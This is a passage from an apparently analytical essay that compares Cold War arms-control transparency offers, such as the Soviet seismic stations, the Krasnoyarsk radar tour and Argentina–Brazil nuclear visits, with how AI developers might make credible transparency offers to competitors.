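| American reactors, 1967 | Not very: weapons plants stayed closed | Yes in principle, but inspections were few | West Germany and Italy wanted equal treatment first | Yes, but slowly |
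| Soviet test pause and seismic stations, 1985–87 | Yes, if the Soviets needed the tests | Yes, very well | No: Washington wanted to keep testing | Private scientists could answer, but the government refused |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987 | Yes: it drew attention to a violation | Only whether the radar was working | Washington wanted the radar dismantled | Hardly: Congress was almost unanimous |
| Shikhany, 1987 | Somewhat: it gave up long-held secrecy | Only what was on display | American officials were divided | Only partly: Congress had approved new weapons |
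| Argentina and Brazil, from 1987 | Yes: it revealed secret technology | Roughly how advanced each plant was | Brazil was hesitant but already talking | Yes: both presidents wanted better relations |
| Soviet biological sites, 1991 | Yes: the program was illegal | Well enough to deepen suspicion | Yes: London and Washington wanted the program ended | Yes, but Soviet officials kept denying it |
| American warheads, 2010 | Not very: outsiders had a close estimate | Not directly | Britain favored openness, China didn't | Yes in Britain, apparently not in China |

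Offers that required a large sacrifice did not reliably get a good response. The Soviet test pause was probably the largest sacrifice on the list, and Washington refused to join it. Johnson's offer and the warhead figure required little sacrifice, yet some of the countries Johnson wanted to persuade eventually joined the treaty, and Britain published its own warhead count. Reassurance theory explains why a gesture is easier to believe when it involves sacrifice, but Washington could believe that Soviet testing had stopped and still want to continue its own tests.

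Good checks didn't guarantee a response either. The seismic stations provided the best check but didn't persuade Washington to stop testing, while Britain responded to a figure nobody could verify directly. A response seems to have depended more on whether the other side already wanted something similar. Johnson addressed a West German complaint, and Alfonsín approached a neighbor already talking to him.

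Immediate reactions were also a poor predictor of later ones. Officials usually called an offer a welcome step and kept their existing policies. Britain responded to the warhead figure after 23 days, and Brazil opened Aramar after nine months. The Soviet Union admitted the violation about two years after the tour of Krasnoyarsk, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came more than five years after Shikhany. The two fastest responses came from a close ally and from a neighbor already involved in talks.

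Seven cases are too few to show which feature mattered most. Even if each of the four questions had a yes-or-no answer, there would be 16 possible combinations. These offers are also easy to find because people remember them. Offers that everyone ignored probably left fewer records, so the list may make transparency look more successful than it usually was.

The offers may also have been more a result of better relations than a cause of them, because politics was changing quickly at the time. Five of the seven cases date from 1986–91, and four of those involve the Soviet Union, whose foreign policy Mikhail Gorbachev was changing in many other ways. He might have reached the same agreements without transparency offers such as allowing a radar to be filmed. Argentina and Brazil had both recently left military rule.

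### Which lessons apply to companies and chips

A developer can copy the way Johnson answered a specific complaint. Before publishing anything, it could ask competitors what evidence would lead them to slow down, and then provide that evidence. If competitors are worried about a company's internal use of models and it publishes its pretraining loss instead, it repeats the Soviets' mistake at Krasnoyarsk, where the tour addressed a secondary question.

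A developer can choose which data centers visitors see, just as the Soviet army chose which weapons to display at Shikhany. The visits to the biological laboratories showed that visitors are harder to mislead when they already know what a former employee has said. Developers that discourage their staff from talking to outsiders therefore weaken their own transparency offers.

The seismic project is a good precedent for nonprofits such as METR. NRDC got instruments into a secret part of the Soviet Union within weeks, before the two governments had begun formal talks on verifying a test ban. But it needed the Soviet government's approval, and it couldn't make the US government act on the results. METR likewise needs a developer's approval to examine its systems, and it can't make rival developers act on the findings.

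Its technical success is much harder to repeat with AI. A country that tests a nuclear weapon can't prevent the explosion from sending waves through the ground, but a training run produces no comparably clear signal outside the building.

Chips can also be switched to a different use faster than older military technology could. A half-finished radar takes months or years to complete, so photographs of it stay useful for a while, but the findings from a single tour of a data center can be out of date within hours.

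Slow responses are a bigger problem in AI than in arms control. With competitors only months behind, a developer that waited as long as Alfonsín did for a return visit could lose its whole lead. It might do better to make a small offer with a fixed end date and extend it only if a competitor responds. Companies can in principle respond faster than governments because they don't need a treaty or a Senate vote, but antitrust law may stop them from arranging a joint slowdown. They also compete for the same customers, so showing a competitor an advanced training method would hurt a company more directly than showing Pilcaniyeu hurt Argentina.

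A foreign government would also consider what the party making the offer controls. The Soviet leadership could stop nuclear testing throughout the country, and Johnson could open both government and private reactors to inspection, but Amodei can postpone only Anthropic's training runs.
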